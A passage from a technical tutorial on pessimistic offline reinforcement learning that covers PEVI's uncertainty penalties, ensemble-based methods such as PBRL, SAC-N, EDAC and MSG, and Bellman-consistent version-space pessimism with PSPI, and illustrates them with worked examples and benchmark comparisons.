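$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = -\sum_h \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[e_h] + \sum_h \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[e_h] + \sum_h \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\hat Q_h(s_h,\pi^*) - \hat Q_h(s_h,\hat\pi)\big].$$

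The last sum is never positive for a greedy policy. The middle sum measures estimation error on the optimal path. Random errors in an unbiased estimate tend to cancel in this sum because $\pi^*$ does not depend on the dataset. They do not cancel in the first sum, because $\hat\pi$ and $e_h$ come from the same data and $\hat\pi$ favors actions whose estimates happen to be too high. Jin and colleagues call this spurious correlation.

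The same effect made the highest of ten unbiased estimates almost always too high. A valid penalty makes $e_h$ nonnegative at every state-action pair. The first sum then can't add to the loss, whichever policy the algorithm picks, so only the error on the optimal path remains.

### The linear case

To use PEVI, one needs a formula for $b_h$. Jin and colleagues derive one for linear MDPs, in which a known feature vector $\phi(s,a)$ with $d$ entries determines both the mean reward and the transition probabilities linearly. The backup of any function is then linear in $\phi$, so Bellman completeness comes for free. The regression in step 1 becomes ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$ on the weights. The uncertainty term is

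$$b_h(s,a) = \beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top \Sigma_h^{-1}\phi(s,a)}, \qquad \Sigma_h = \sum_{i=1}^{K}\phi(s_h^i,a_h^i)\,\phi(s_h^i,a_h^i)^\top + \lambda I.$$

The matrix $\Sigma_h$ measures how much data there is in each direction of feature space. In the tabular case, each state-action pair has its own feature, and the square root equals $1/\sqrt{N_h(s,a)+\lambda}$, where $N_h(s,a)$ is the number of visits to $(s,a)$ at step $h$.

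Suppose there are two features, $\lambda = 1$ and 102 episodes. At step $h$, 99 of the recorded actions have feature vector $(1,0)$ and 3 have $(0,1)$, so $\Sigma_h$ is diagonal with entries 100 and 4.

| Features | Times in the data | Square root in the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$ | 99 | 0.10 |
| $(0, 1)$ | 3 | 0.50 |
| $(0.8, 0.6)$ | 0 | 0.31 |

The third action never occurs in the data, yet its penalty is smaller than that of the second, which occurs three times. The linear assumption lets the learner combine what it knows about the two recorded kinds of action. But if all the recorded actions had contained the two features in equal amounts, the learner could estimate only the sum of the two weights, and an action with just one of the features would get a large penalty.

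The theorem holds for $\lambda = 1$ and a penalty multiplier of $\beta = c\,dH\sqrt{\log(2dHK/\delta)}$, where $c$ is an unspecified constant. In the example, with $H = 10$ and $\delta = 0.05$, $\beta$ is about $67c$. If $c$ were 1, even the action with 99 samples would have a penalty of 6.7, although no return can exceed 10. Practitioners with a dataset of ordinary size therefore have to choose a much smaller $\beta$ by hand, which the guarantee does not cover.

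If the optimal policy's features make up at least a fixed fraction of the data, the loss of PEVI is at most of order $d^{3/2}H^2/\sqrt{K}$, up to logarithms. Jin and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For every algorithm there is a linear MDP and a dataset on which

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi)}{\sum_h \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\sqrt{\phi^\top\Sigma_h^{-1}\phi}}\right] \ge c'$$

for some fixed $c' > 0$. In the hard example, the first action determines the chance of ending up in a state that pays 1 at every remaining step rather than one that pays 0. Two of the actions have similar chances, and the learner has to tell from limited data which is better. PEVI matches this bound up to the factor $\beta$, which is roughly $dH$.

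Jin and colleagues conclude that pessimism is minimax optimal when suboptimality is divided by a measure of how hard it is to evaluate the optimal policy. Xiao and colleagues used the same kind of criterion when they singled out the lower confidence bound among bandit rules. Both criteria penalize an algorithm only lightly for missing a good policy that the data barely cover.

### From known features to Q-networks

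Because the final layer of a Q-network is linear, its inputs can be used as $\phi$, but rewards and transitions are not guaranteed to be linear in these features. The network also learns the features from the same data, and they change throughout training. If it gives an unseen action nearly the same features as a common one, the formula assigns the unseen action low uncertainty. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, warns that applying linear-MDP bounds to arbitrary deep features violates realizability and can produce misleading confidence.

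*Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduces PBRL, an algorithm that avoids choosing features. PBRL trains ten Q-networks from different random starting weights and uses the standard deviation of their predictions, $U(s,a)$, as the uncertainty. Bayesian linear regression connects this method to PEVI. If the weights have a Gaussian prior with covariance $I/\lambda$ and the labels have noise of variance 1, the posterior standard deviation of the predicted value is exactly $\sqrt{\phi^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi}$. In the example above, predictions from weight vectors drawn from the posterior would have a standard deviation of about 0.1 on the common action and 0.5 on the rare one. An ensemble that behaved like a sample from the posterior would thus compute the linear penalty without needing an explicit $\phi$. This is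 only an analogy for deep networks, because their training labels depend on their own predictions and change during training.

PBRL has two kinds of training target. For a recorded transition, critic $k$ (the usual name for a Q-network in an actor-critic algorithm) has the target

$$y_k = r + \gamma\big[Q_k(s',a') - \beta_{\text{in}}\,U(s',a')\big],$$

where $a'$ comes from the current policy. For each recorded state, PBRL also draws ten actions from the current policy and trains the critic towards

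$$y_k = \max\{0,\; Q_k(s,a) - \beta_{\text{out}}\,U(s,a)\}.$$

On 15 D4RL datasets for the three simulated robots, PBRL averaged a score of 74.4 over five seeds. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the values of the policy's actions without measuring uncertainty, averaged 67.4. A variant of PBRL that adds a fixed random network to each critic averaged 76.7.

The ablations show that the method's performance depends mostly on the second target. Performance was poor without the extra actions, but adding just two per state improved it greatly. Bai and colleagues tried replacing the second target with weight penalties, spectral normalization (which limits how steep the network can be) and low starting values, but none of these worked. Setting the target to 0 for every sampled action was too pessimistic and also lowered the values of recorded actions. The number of critics mattered less,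 and final scores were similar with six, eight and ten.

The first target looks more like PEVI, but its multiplier $\beta_{\text{in}}$ is only 0.01, and the best results came from values between 0.0001 and 0.01, which are so small that the penalty almost vanishes. The second target's multiplier, $\beta_{\text{out}}$, starts at 5 and falls to 0.2. This target is always the current estimate minus a penalty, so training keeps pushing the value down for as long as the critics disagree. The total deduction depends on how long training lasts and how strongly nearby data counteract it, so it is not $\beta_{\text{out}}U$ or any other fixed multiple of the uncertainty. Bai and colleagues prove that extra samples preserve a valid penalty in a linear MDP, but only if those samples' targets are the true backups, which nobody can compute for actions missing from the data.

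### The minimum over many critics

An even simpler version of the idea needs no extra samples. Online actor-critic algorithms such as SAC commonly train two critics and use the lower prediction, to counteract overestimation. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, increased the number from 2 to $N$ and called the result SAC-N. All the critics share the target

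$$y = r + \gamma\Big[\min_{j=1,\dots,N} Q_j(s',a') - \alpha\log\pi(a'\mid s')\Big],$$

in which the logarithm is SAC's usual reward for randomness. The policy maximizes the same minimum.

Taking a minimum amounts to subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation. If the predictions for an action are independent draws from a Gaussian with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, their expected minimum is approximately

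$$m - \Phi^{-1}\left(\frac{N-\pi/8}{N-\pi/4+1}\right)\sigma,$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function and $\pi$ is here the number 3.14. The multiplier is about 0.6 for 2 critics, 1.6 for 10, 2.3 for 50 and 3.0 for 500. Fifty times as many critics do not even double the penalty between 10 and 500.

On hopper-medium, ordinary SAC scored 0.8 and SAC-N with 500 critics scored 100.3. Over 18 robot datasets with four seeds each, SAC averaged 16.2, CQL 73.7 and SAC-N 84.5. The experiments varied almost nothing except the number of critics, so they are strong evidence that the penalty itself causes the improvement. The drawback is the size of the ensemble. Five critics or fewer were enough on the replay datasets, which contain varied behaviour, but the hopper tasks without replay data needed 200 to 500. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes that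 SAC-N often needs a large ensemble for stable performance. The hopper result may be fragile, too. *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026), which takes its baseline scores from published benchmark reports, lists SAC-N at only 40.8 on hopper-medium, although its SAC-N scores on most of the other datasets are close to the original ones.

An and colleagues traced the need for so many critics to the slopes of the Q-functions. Training makes the critics agree at the recorded actions. Suppose that they all predict 5 at a recorded action and all have slope 2 there. At a distance of 0.1 they will all predict 5.2, and the minimum subtracts nothing, whether or not 5.2 is right. More generally, for a small step of length $k$ in the direction $w$,

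$$\text{Var}\big(Q_j(s,a+kw)\big) \approx k^2\, w^\top\, \text{Var}\big(\nabla_a Q_j(s,a)\big)\, w,$$

so the penalty near the data disappears in any direction in which the slopes agree. On hopper-medium, SAC-N did worse when the slopes were more similar.

Their second algorithm, EDAC, therefore adds a term to the critics' loss that pushes the slopes apart:

$$\frac{\eta}{N-1}\sum_{i\ne j}\big\langle \nabla_a Q_i(s,a),\, \nabla_a Q_j(s,a)\big\rangle,$$

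with gradients scaled to length 1 and $(s,a)$ taken from the dataset. Setting $\eta = 0$ gives back SAC-N. EDAC averaged 85.2 on the same 18 datasets with fewer than 50 critics on the hopper tasks. On one graphics card it took 30.8 seconds per thousand updates, against 44.1 for SAC with 500 critics and 38.2 for CQL.

The added term matters most when data are scarce. On a D4RL task in which a simulated hand twirls a pen, with 5,000 transitions of human demonstrations, SAC-N scored 9.5, plain imitation 25.8 and EDAC 52.1. The term also changes why the critics disagree. In PBRL and SAC-N, they disagree where the data don't determine their values. EDAC additionally trains them to disagree about actions close to the recorded ones, by an amount that depends on $\eta$. Data at neighbouring actions can still force the critics' slopes to agree, but without such data, the disagreement is closer to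 a penalty on distance from the data than to an estimate of uncertainty.

### Shared and independent targets

SAC-N and EDAC train every critic on the same pessimistic target. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) showed that this common practice can turn the penalty into a bonus, because lowering a label at one input can raise the fitted function at others. For example, if a straight line pivots around a fixed point, lowering one side raises the other.

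Suppose the critics' estimates have a standard deviation of 1 at a pair B and 0.1 at a pair A, and that raising the regression label for a transition into B by 1 lowers the fitted value at A by 0.5. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a shared target that subtracts one standard deviation at B lowers that label by 0.9, which raises the value at A by 0.45. Subtracting A's own standard deviation of 0.1 still leaves the value 0.35 higher than it would be with no pessimism. If each critic instead bootstraps only from itself, the disagreement about B carries over to A. When the two sources of disagreement are independent, their variances add, so B's contribution increases the disagreement at A even though the label's effect on A is negative. The standard deviation at A becomes $\sqrt{0.1^2+0.45^2} \approx 0.46$, and a lower bound computed at the end subtracts this amount.

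Ghasemipour and colleagues prove the general version for infinitely wide networks, whose training has an exact mathematical description. Let the matrix $C$ describe how strongly the fitted value at each next state and action responds to each label, and let $z_i$ be the vector of critic $i$'s leftover differences from its random starting weights. After many rounds, the two penalties are

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_i\Big[\big((I+\gamma C+\gamma^2C^2+\cdots)\,z_i\big)^2\Big]} \qquad\text{and}\qquad (I+\gamma C+\gamma^2C^2+\cdots)\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_i\big[z_i^2\big]},$$

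for independent and shared targets respectively, with squares and roots taken entry by entry. The first cannot be negative. The second can, because $C$ may have negative entries. In a simulation with random linear problems, 221 of 1,000 runs had at least one pair with a bonus. Those problems had 60 input dimensions and only 25 transitions each, so the simulation shows that the reversal can easily occur but not how often it does so in practice.

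The algorithm that Ghasemipour and colleagues propose, MSG, gives each critic its own target and applies the pessimism only when it updates the policy:

$$y_i = r + \gamma\, Q_i(s',a'), \qquad \max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}\Big[\operatorname{mean}_i Q_i(s,a) - \beta\operatorname{std}_i Q_i(s,a)\Big].$$

The multiplier $\beta$ was 4 or 8 in the AntMaze experiments. MSG performed about as well as the best earlier methods on the simulated robots and much better in the larger mazes. The table compares its scores with the published scores of CQL and implicit Q-learning (IQL), which learns values from recorded actions only.

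| AntMaze dataset | CQL | IQL | MSG, 4 critics | MSG, 64 critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| medium-play | 61.2 | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| medium-diverse | 53.7 | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| large-play | 15.8 | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| large-diverse | 14.9 | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

These scores use the best settings for each dataset, which an offline user could not have known. Most also rely on a second source of pessimism, an optional CQL-style term that lowers the values of the policy's actions relative to the recorded ones. Of the four 64-critic results in the table, only the one for large-play used the ensemble without this term.

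Even so, changing two lines of code in the ablation, so that the critics shared a minimum or a lower confidence bound as their target, made MSG fail completely in the mazes with both 4 and 64 critics. On the simulated robots, four critics with a shared minimum did as well as MSG, but using 64 lowered the scores substantially on 7 of 12 datasets. This is hard to reconcile with the results for SAC-N, where adding critics with a shared minimum helped. The implementations differ, and An and colleagues used very different ensemble sizes on different datasets, so neither experiment establishes how harmful shared targets are in general. PBRL combines independent and shared elements, since each critic bootstraps from itself but all subtract the same $U(s',a')$, with a multiplier so small that reversing its sign would hardly matter.

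With 64 independent critics, MSG trained at about a ninth of the speed of a single network. Ghasemipour and colleagues tried three designs that need less compute, but all three failed in the mazes for most settings. One of them, the multi-head ensemble, shares every layer except the last. Of these experiments, it is the closest to the idea of last-layer features, with many linear predictors on top of one learned $\phi$. Its failure suggests that much of the useful disagreement comes from networks that have learned different features.

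### Does disagreement bound the error?

The guarantee for PEVI requires the penalty to exceed the regression error at every state and action. The measurements in these papers show only that the critics' disagreement tends to grow with distance from the data. Bai and colleagues took states from two Walker2d datasets and compared the disagreement for different actions. It was smallest for the recorded actions, slightly larger after a little noise was added, and large for heavily perturbed or random actions. An and colleagues likewise found much larger penalties for random actions than for recorded ones. Neither experiment compared disagreement with the actual error in the estimated value.

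Critics with the same architecture and the same data can share an error, which the spread of their estimates does not measure. In the two rooms, with the crude function class that assigns one value to each action, every critic converges to 10 for "right" and 9 for "left", whatever its starting values. The penalty is therefore 0 for an ensemble of any size, although the estimate for the left room is still 9 too high.

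With the full table, entries without data keep their starting values, so the critics' disagreement there is the spread of those values. Suppose they lie around 8 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Subtracting eight standard deviations lowers the value of staying in the right-hand room from 8 to 7.2. The value of going left, which bootstraps from the same entry, drops from 7.38 to about 6.7, so the policy still stays there. In Bayesian terms, the random starting weights are the prior, and this prior is far too narrow. Independent targets do not help in either case, because they ensure only that the lower bound lies below the average critic, which may be far above the true value.

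Maximizing a lower bound makes this problem worse because it favors actions on which the critics happen to agree. If errors are symmetric and independent, two critics both overrate a given action with probability 1/4, and ten critics all do so with probability about 1/1000. With only two critics, the estimated spread is also very noisy. For Gaussian predictions, half the gap between two critics is less than a tenth of the true standard deviation about 11% of the time. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and Zhang, 2026) uses this half-gap to steer towards actions with low uncertainty, on the premise that they also have low error. Favoring actions on which the critics agree by chance is again a case of spurious correlation, now in the penalty instead of the value. A penalty that was valid at every state-action pair would avoid this problem.

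If disagreement were a well-calibrated measure of error, one multiplier should work more or less everywhere. The published settings are nowhere near each other:

| Algorithm | Critics | Standard deviations subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| PBRL | 10 | 0.01 in targets for recorded actions; from 5 down to 0.2, repeatedly, for sampled actions |
| SAC-N | up to 500 | about 3 with 500 critics |
| MSG | 4 or 64 | 4 or 8 in the policy update |

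The penalties enter the algorithms at different points, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. But a calibrated Gaussian error would exceed four standard deviations in one direction only about once in 30,000 cases, so needing eight suggests that the ensemble's spread understates the error. Ghasemipour and colleagues also report that their ensembles can need the extra CQL-style term on data from a single expert. They argue that the critics cannot make accurate predictions about worse actions without examples of them.

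One could try to measure the mismatch on held-out data and correct for it, and conformal prediction is a standard tool for this. It uses a model's errors on held-out examples to find a threshold that the error on a new example from the same distribution will stay below with, say, 90% probability, without assuming that the errors are Gaussian. Upadhyay's UNIQ applies this idea to an ensemble of state-value networks built on IQL. It computes the held-out errors $|r + \gamma \bar V(s') - \bar V(s)|$, where $\bar V$ is the ensemble average, and divides the ensemble's standard deviation in each state by a high quantile $\hat q$ of these errors. The result determines how cautious the algorithm is in that state.

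This puts disagreement on a common scale across tasks but does not turn it into a bound on the error. Upadhyay describes $\hat q$ as a global scale factor, not a guarantee for each state. One number cannot correct a state whose disagreement is too small relative to other states. The adjustment also goes in the opposite direction from what an error bound would need. Larger held-out errors increase $\hat q$, which shrinks the rescaled disagreement and makes the algorithm less cautious. A correction in the spirit of PEVI would instead multiply the disagreement by the factor by which the errors exceed it.

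UNIQ averaged 85.2 on nine robot datasets, compared with 81.6 for IQL and 92.9 for EDAC. In the ablations, which used a single seed, removing the rescaling lowered the score on hopper-medium-replay from 59.3 to 16.1. But the full method scored 101.6 on the same dataset in the main results, so a single run is weak evidence. A separate penalty in UNIQ subtracts a multiple of the ensemble's standard deviation from the value targets, and no multiple worked on every dataset. Subtracting one standard deviation gave 77.4 on walker2d-medium and 13.7 on hopper-medium-replay, compared with 82.5 and 58.1 without the penalty.

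A better conformal method would still rely on held-out transitions from the behaviour policy, which can be used to measure the critics' errors only on actions that policy takes. PEVI's bound must also hold for other actions, because a greedy policy tends to choose them, and a fixed dataset contains no outcomes for checking the bound on those actions.

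## Bellman-consistent pessimism: the worst value function the data allow

The three-line argument needs only one number for each policy, a lower bound on its value at the start. Pessimistic value iteration (PEVI) gets this number from lower bounds at every state and action, including those where a fixed dataset offers no check. Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, bound the initial value directly. They treat every function in $\mathcal{F}$ as a candidate for a policy's Q-function and discard the candidates that clearly violate the Bellman equation on the recorded transitions. The survivors form the policy's version space,

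$$\mathcal{F}_\pi = \big\{f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat{\mathcal{E}}(f;\pi) \le \varepsilon_0\big\},$$

where $\hat{\mathcal{E}}(f;\pi)$ estimates the mean squared Bellman error. A policy's score is the lowest initial value among its survivors, $J^-(\pi) = \min_{f\in\mathcal{F}_\pi} J_f(\pi)$, and the algorithm picks the policy $\hat\pi$ in $\Pi$ with the highest score.

In the two rooms, with the full table and unlimited data from the shuttling policy, this rule gives the correct answer. For the policy that always goes right, the data require $f(\text{left},\text{right}) = 1 + 0.9\,f(\text{right},\text{right})$, where the room comes first and the action second, but they do not constrain $f(\text{right},\text{right})$. The rule gives that entry the lowest possible value, 0, so no one has to set it by hand. The policy then scores 1 from the left room, which is its true value. For the shuttling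 policy, the recorded transitions determine both values it uses, and it scores 5.26.

### Why the error estimate needs a second regression

The simplest estimate of the Bellman error is the average squared difference between $f(s,a)$ and the label $r + \gamma f(s',\pi)$ over the transitions in the data. This works in the two rooms, where every move is deterministic. When outcomes are random, the average also includes the variance of the labels, which depends on $f$.

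Suppose a start state leads to state $u$ or state $v$ with equal probability and no reward. The episode then ends with a reward of 0 from $u$ or 10 from $v$. There is one action, $\gamma = 0.9$, and half of the transitions in a very large dataset begin at the start state. The table compares the true values with the function that minimizes the average squared difference.

| Function | Start | $u$ | $v$ | Average squared difference | Label noise | Bellman error |
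|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 4.5 | 0 | 10 | 10.13 | 10.13 | 0 |
| Minimizer | 4.5 | 2.24 | 7.76 | 5.59 | 3.09 | 2.50 |

The minimizer assigns the wrong values to both $u$ and $v$, and more data would not fix this. Moving the two values closer together makes the labels at the start state less noisy, which lowers the loss by more than the errors at $u$ and $v$ raise it.

In 1995 Baird proposed drawing two independent next states from the same state and action. The product of the two differences is then correct on average. This "double sampling" requires returning to the same state at will, which a simulator allows and a log does not. Xie and colleagues instead use a correction from 2008 that estimates the noise with a second regression and subtracts it:

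$$\hat{\mathcal{E}}(f;\pi) = \hat{\mathcal{L}}(f;f,\pi) - \min_{g\in\mathcal{F}} \hat{\mathcal{L}}(g;f,\pi), \qquad \hat{\mathcal{L}}(g;f,\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(s,a,r,s')\in\mathcal{D}}\big(g(s,a) - r - \gamma f(s',\pi)\big)^2.$$

The function $g$ is the member of the class that best predicts the labels $f$ generates, and its remaining error is treated as noise. With enough data, the best possible predictor is the Bellman backup $\mathcal{T}^\pi f$. If the class doesn't contain it, $g$ can fit the labels badly. Subtracting its error then removes more than the noise, and functions with large Bellman errors are not ruled out. If the class contains only one function, the estimated Bellman error is exactly 0, however bad that function is.

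### The single-policy guarantee

The threshold $\varepsilon_0$ is of order $V_{\max}^2\log(|\mathcal{F}||\Pi|/\delta)/n$. With high probability, this is large enough to keep every $Q^\pi$ in its own version space and small enough that any survivor for the comparator has a true mean squared Bellman error of at most $2\varepsilon_0$. By the three-line argument, the loss against a comparator $\pi_{\text{cp}}$ is at most $J(\pi_{\text{cp}}) - J^-(\pi_{\text{cp}})$. If $f$ is the survivor that gives the comparator its score, then

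$$\begin{aligned}
J(\pi_{\text{cp}}) - J^-(\pi_{\text{cp}}) &= \tfrac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi_{\text{cp}}}}\big[\mathcal{T}^{\pi_{\text{cp}}}f - f\big] && \text{by the identity for value errors} \\
&\le \tfrac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{C_{\pi_{\text{cp}}}\,\mathbb{E}_{d^D}\big[(f-\mathcal{T}^{\pi_{\text{cp}}}f)^2\big]} && \text{by coverage} \\
&\le \tfrac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{2\,C_{\pi_{\text{cp}}}\,\varepsilon_0}.
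\end{aligned}$$

Inserting $\varepsilon_0$ gives, up to a constant factor,

$$J(\pi_{\text{cp}}) - J(\hat\pi) \lesssim \frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\pi_{\text{cp}}}\log(|\mathcal{F}||\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

This is the earlier bound for minimizing the Bellman error, with the comparator's coefficient in place of the largest coefficient in $\Pi$. The algorithm doesn't need that coefficient as an input. If the behaviour policy is in $\Pi$, its coefficient is 1, so the learned policy can't be much worse than the one that collected the data.

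The three-line argument requires realizability, meaning that the class contains the true Q-function of every policy in $\Pi$. Otherwise, a policy's score may not be a lower bound. The last inequality also uses completeness, which keeps functions with large Bellman errors out of the version space. Xie and colleagues assume completeness for all policies, but Jiang and Xie point out that this proof needs it only for the comparator. For other policies, a lack of completeness can only lower the score, because $Q^\pi$ equals its own Bellman backup and so always passes the test.

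Without realizability, the true value function may lie outside the set of functions that fit the data, and taking the worst case over that set then offers no protection. This happens in the two-room example with the crude class, which has one value per action. For the policy that always goes right, only one function in the class fits the data, and it gives a "lower bound" of 10, although the policy's true value is 1. The algorithm therefore prefers this policy to shuttling, which scores 5.26.

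Xie and colleagues also treat comparators that the data only partly cover. Their proof splits the comparator's occupancy into a covered portion and a remainder. The remainder adds an error that depends on how much the surviving functions disagree there, so a good policy that spends 1% of its time outside the data can still be a useful comparator. The split appears only in the proof, so the user does not have to choose where coverage ends, a choice that some earlier algorithms required.

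The explicit constants in the proof are very large. With $\gamma = 0.99$, perfect coverage and a logarithm of only 20, the bound falls below $V_{\max}$ once $n$ exceeds about 2.3 billion, which is over a thousand times the size of the largest HalfCheetah dataset in D4RL. The theorem helps explain how the loss scales with coverage and data, but not how large it will be on a benchmark.

### One bound on the whole function or a bound at every point

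Suppose a clinic has unlimited records of two treatments. One combines half a dose of drug A with half a dose of drug B and has an average benefit of 0.5. The other is drug C, with an average benefit of 0.3. All benefits lie between 0 and 1 and are proportional to dose, so the full-dose benefits satisfy $w_A + w_B = 1$, and the clinic can learn nothing more about them from the records. The combination is no longer available, so the clinic must choose one of the three single drugs, and it may choose at random.

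| Policy | Score from bounds at every action | Score from whole functions |
|---|---|---|
| always C | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| always A, or always B | 0 | 0 |
| A or B by a coin flip | 0 | 0.5 |

Drugs A and B each have a lower bound of 0 because either one might be worthless. But they can't both be worthless, since $w_A = 0$ forces $w_B = 1$. The coin flip between them is worth exactly 0.5 under every function that fits the records. Pointwise pessimism picks drug C because it combines two worst cases that can't both be true.

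For linear function classes, this difference shows up in the coverage each approach needs. Write $\Sigma_D = \mathbb{E}_{d^D}[\phi\phi^\top]$ for the data's average feature matrix. The coefficients are roughly

$$\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[\phi]^\top\Sigma_D^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[\phi] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Big(\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}\sqrt{\phi^\top\Sigma_D^{-1}\phi}\Big)^2$$

for whole-function and pointwise pessimism respectively. The length of an average vector is never more than the average length, so the whole-function coefficient is never the larger of the two. If half of the clinic's records are of the combination, it is 2 for the coin flip. The pointwise coefficient is infinite, because the records contain nothing that separates A from B.

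The version with the average feature vector comes from Jiang and Xie's later analysis. The linear theorem of Xie and colleagues has the same kind of coverage term as PEVI, but its error grows as $\sqrt{d}$ instead of $d$, where $d$ is the number of features, provided the set of actions is finite and small. With 100 features, it therefore needs about a hundredth of the data for the same error. The conference version missed a possible factor of the number of actions. The corrected proof avoids this factor by using softmax policies, which choose actions with probabilities proportional to the exponential of a linear score.

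Whole-function pessimism also requires a weaker assumption about the function class. PEVI backs up a fitted function minus a penalty, and this difference generally lies outside $\mathcal{F}$, so its analysis usually assumes that $\mathcal{F}$ contains the backup of every function. Jiang and Xie show that for a linear class this assumption can hold only in a linear MDP. Whole-function pessimism instead assumes Bellman completeness, which covers only backups of functions already in $\mathcal{F}$. Bellman completeness can hold, for example, when the learner does not know the features of a linear MDP but has a set of candidates, a case that PEVI cannot handle.

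The disadvantage of the version-space rule is that it is harder to compute. PEVI works backwards and finds the best action state by state, but the version-space rule has a different worst function for each policy, so it would have to score every policy in $\Pi$.

### A tractable version

Xie and colleagues avoid this search with pessimistic soft policy iteration (PSPI), which alternates between a pessimistic critic and a gradual policy update. It starts from the policy $\pi_1$ that chooses all actions with equal probability. In each round $k = 1,\dots,K$ it computes

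$$f_k = \arg\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\Big(J_f(\pi_k) + \lambda\,\hat{\mathcal{E}}(f;\pi_k)\Big), \qquad \pi_{k+1}(a\mid s) \propto \pi_k(a\mid s)\,e^{\eta f_k(s,a)}.$$

The critic picks the function that minimizes the value assigned to the current policy plus a penalty for violating the Bellman equation. This penalty replaces the hard limit $\varepsilon_0$. The update multiplies each action's probability by an exponential weight. The output is a mixture of all $K$ policies. At the start of each episode, it draws one of them at random and follows it to the end, so its value is the average of their values.

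The clinic example shows why the update has to be gradual. If the current policy always chooses A, the worst value function that fits the records has $w_A = 0$ and $w_B = 1$. A greedy update would switch to B, the critic would then set $w_B = 0$, and the policy would alternate forever. Exponential weights with a small $\eta$ instead base the policy on accumulated values. Over many rounds, A and B each average about 0.5 while C stays at 0.3, so the probability of C falls toward zero and A and B remain nearly balanced.

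The analysis uses the same three-part split of the loss that explained spurious correlation, now in discounted form and with $f_k$ as the estimate:

$$J(\pi_{\text{cp}}) - J(\pi_k) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_{\text{cp}}}}\big[f_k(s,\pi_{\text{cp}}) - f_k(s,\pi_k)\big]}_{\text{policy gap}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi_{\text{cp}}}}\big[\mathcal{T}^{\pi_k}f_k - f_k\big]}_{\text{error on the comparator's path}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi_k}}\big[f_k - \mathcal{T}^{\pi_k}f_k\big]}_{\text{error on the learner's path}}\Big).$$

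- **Error on the learner's path.** This equals $(1-\gamma)\big(J_{f_k}(\pi_k) - J(\pi_k)\big)$, the amount by which the critic overrates the current policy. Pessimism makes it at most zero, apart from a small term due to the penalty. In fitted Q-learning, the corresponding error is what forces the data to cover every policy.
- **Error on the comparator's path.** The critic has a small Bellman error on the data, and coverage of the comparator carries this over to the comparator's path. Since the backup here uses $\pi_k$, PSPI needs completeness for every policy that it might produce, not just for the comparator.
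- **Policy gap.** A policy that was greedy with respect to $f_k$ would make this at most zero, but the algorithm can compute $f_k$ only after it has fixed $\pi_k$. Exponential weights are a standard answer to this problem in online learning, where an opponent chooses the payoffs after seeing the player's strategy. With a suitable $\eta$, the gap averaged over all rounds is at most $2V_{\max}\sqrt{2\log|\mathcal{A}|/K}$ in every state, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions.

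In the clinic example, the greedy update would leave the policy gap against the coin flip at 0.5 in every round. Exponential weights shrink the gap slowly. With ten actions, the guaranteed upper bound on the gap falls below 1% of $V_{\max}$ after about 184,000 rounds, and each round requires solving a separate optimization problem for the critic.

PSPI also needs more data than the version-space rule. A larger $\lambda$ enforces the Bellman equation more strictly but allows the critic to overrate the current policy by up to $\lambda\varepsilon_0$, because even the true Q-function has some estimated Bellman error. A smaller $\lambda$ allows a squared Bellman error of order $V_{\max}/\lambda$. The best $\lambda$ gives a loss of order $n^{-1/3}$ for linear classes. In general, the set of policies PSPI can produce grows with the number of rounds, and the guarantee weakens to $n^{-1/5}$. Halving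 the loss then takes 32 times as much data, compared with 8 times in the linear case and 4 times for the version-space rule.

For linear classes, the critic's problem is convex and quadratic. For neural networks, the second regression in $\hat{\mathcal{E}}$ makes it a minimax problem, which is hard to train reliably. The update also requires storing every past critic. Xie and colleagues ran no experiments. The deep implementation, adversarially trained actor-critic, changes several of these steps. The version-space rule is still in use, and *OPRIDE* (2026) bases a method for offline RL from preferences on it.

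### A linear actor-critic

*Provable Benefits of Actor-Critic Methods for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zanette, Wainwright and Brunskill, 2021) uses a similar design for linear functions and a finite number of steps. Like PEVI, its critic fits regressions backwards through the steps, but it shifts the regression weights instead of subtracting a penalty from the fitted values. The critic is allowed to shift the weights further in feature directions with little data, and it chooses all the shifts together to minimize the policy's initial value. This minimization is a second-order cone program, which is convex. The actor updates a softmax policy, as in PSPI.

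Because only the weights change, the pessimistic value function stays linear. In the clinic, such a critic would lower $w_A$ only by raising $w_B$, as whole-function pessimism requires. The method requires the backup of any linear function under a softmax policy to be linear, which Zanette and colleagues prove is a strictly weaker condition than a linear MDP. They also allow adaptively collected data, as PEVI does, whereas Xie and colleagues assume independent transitions. The guarantee holds against any comparator, including one that depends on the data, and matches a lower bound up to logarithmic factors. These results rely on the restriction to linear functions. PSPI covers general function classes, but its guarantee has a slower rate.

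### Coverage and realizability are not enough

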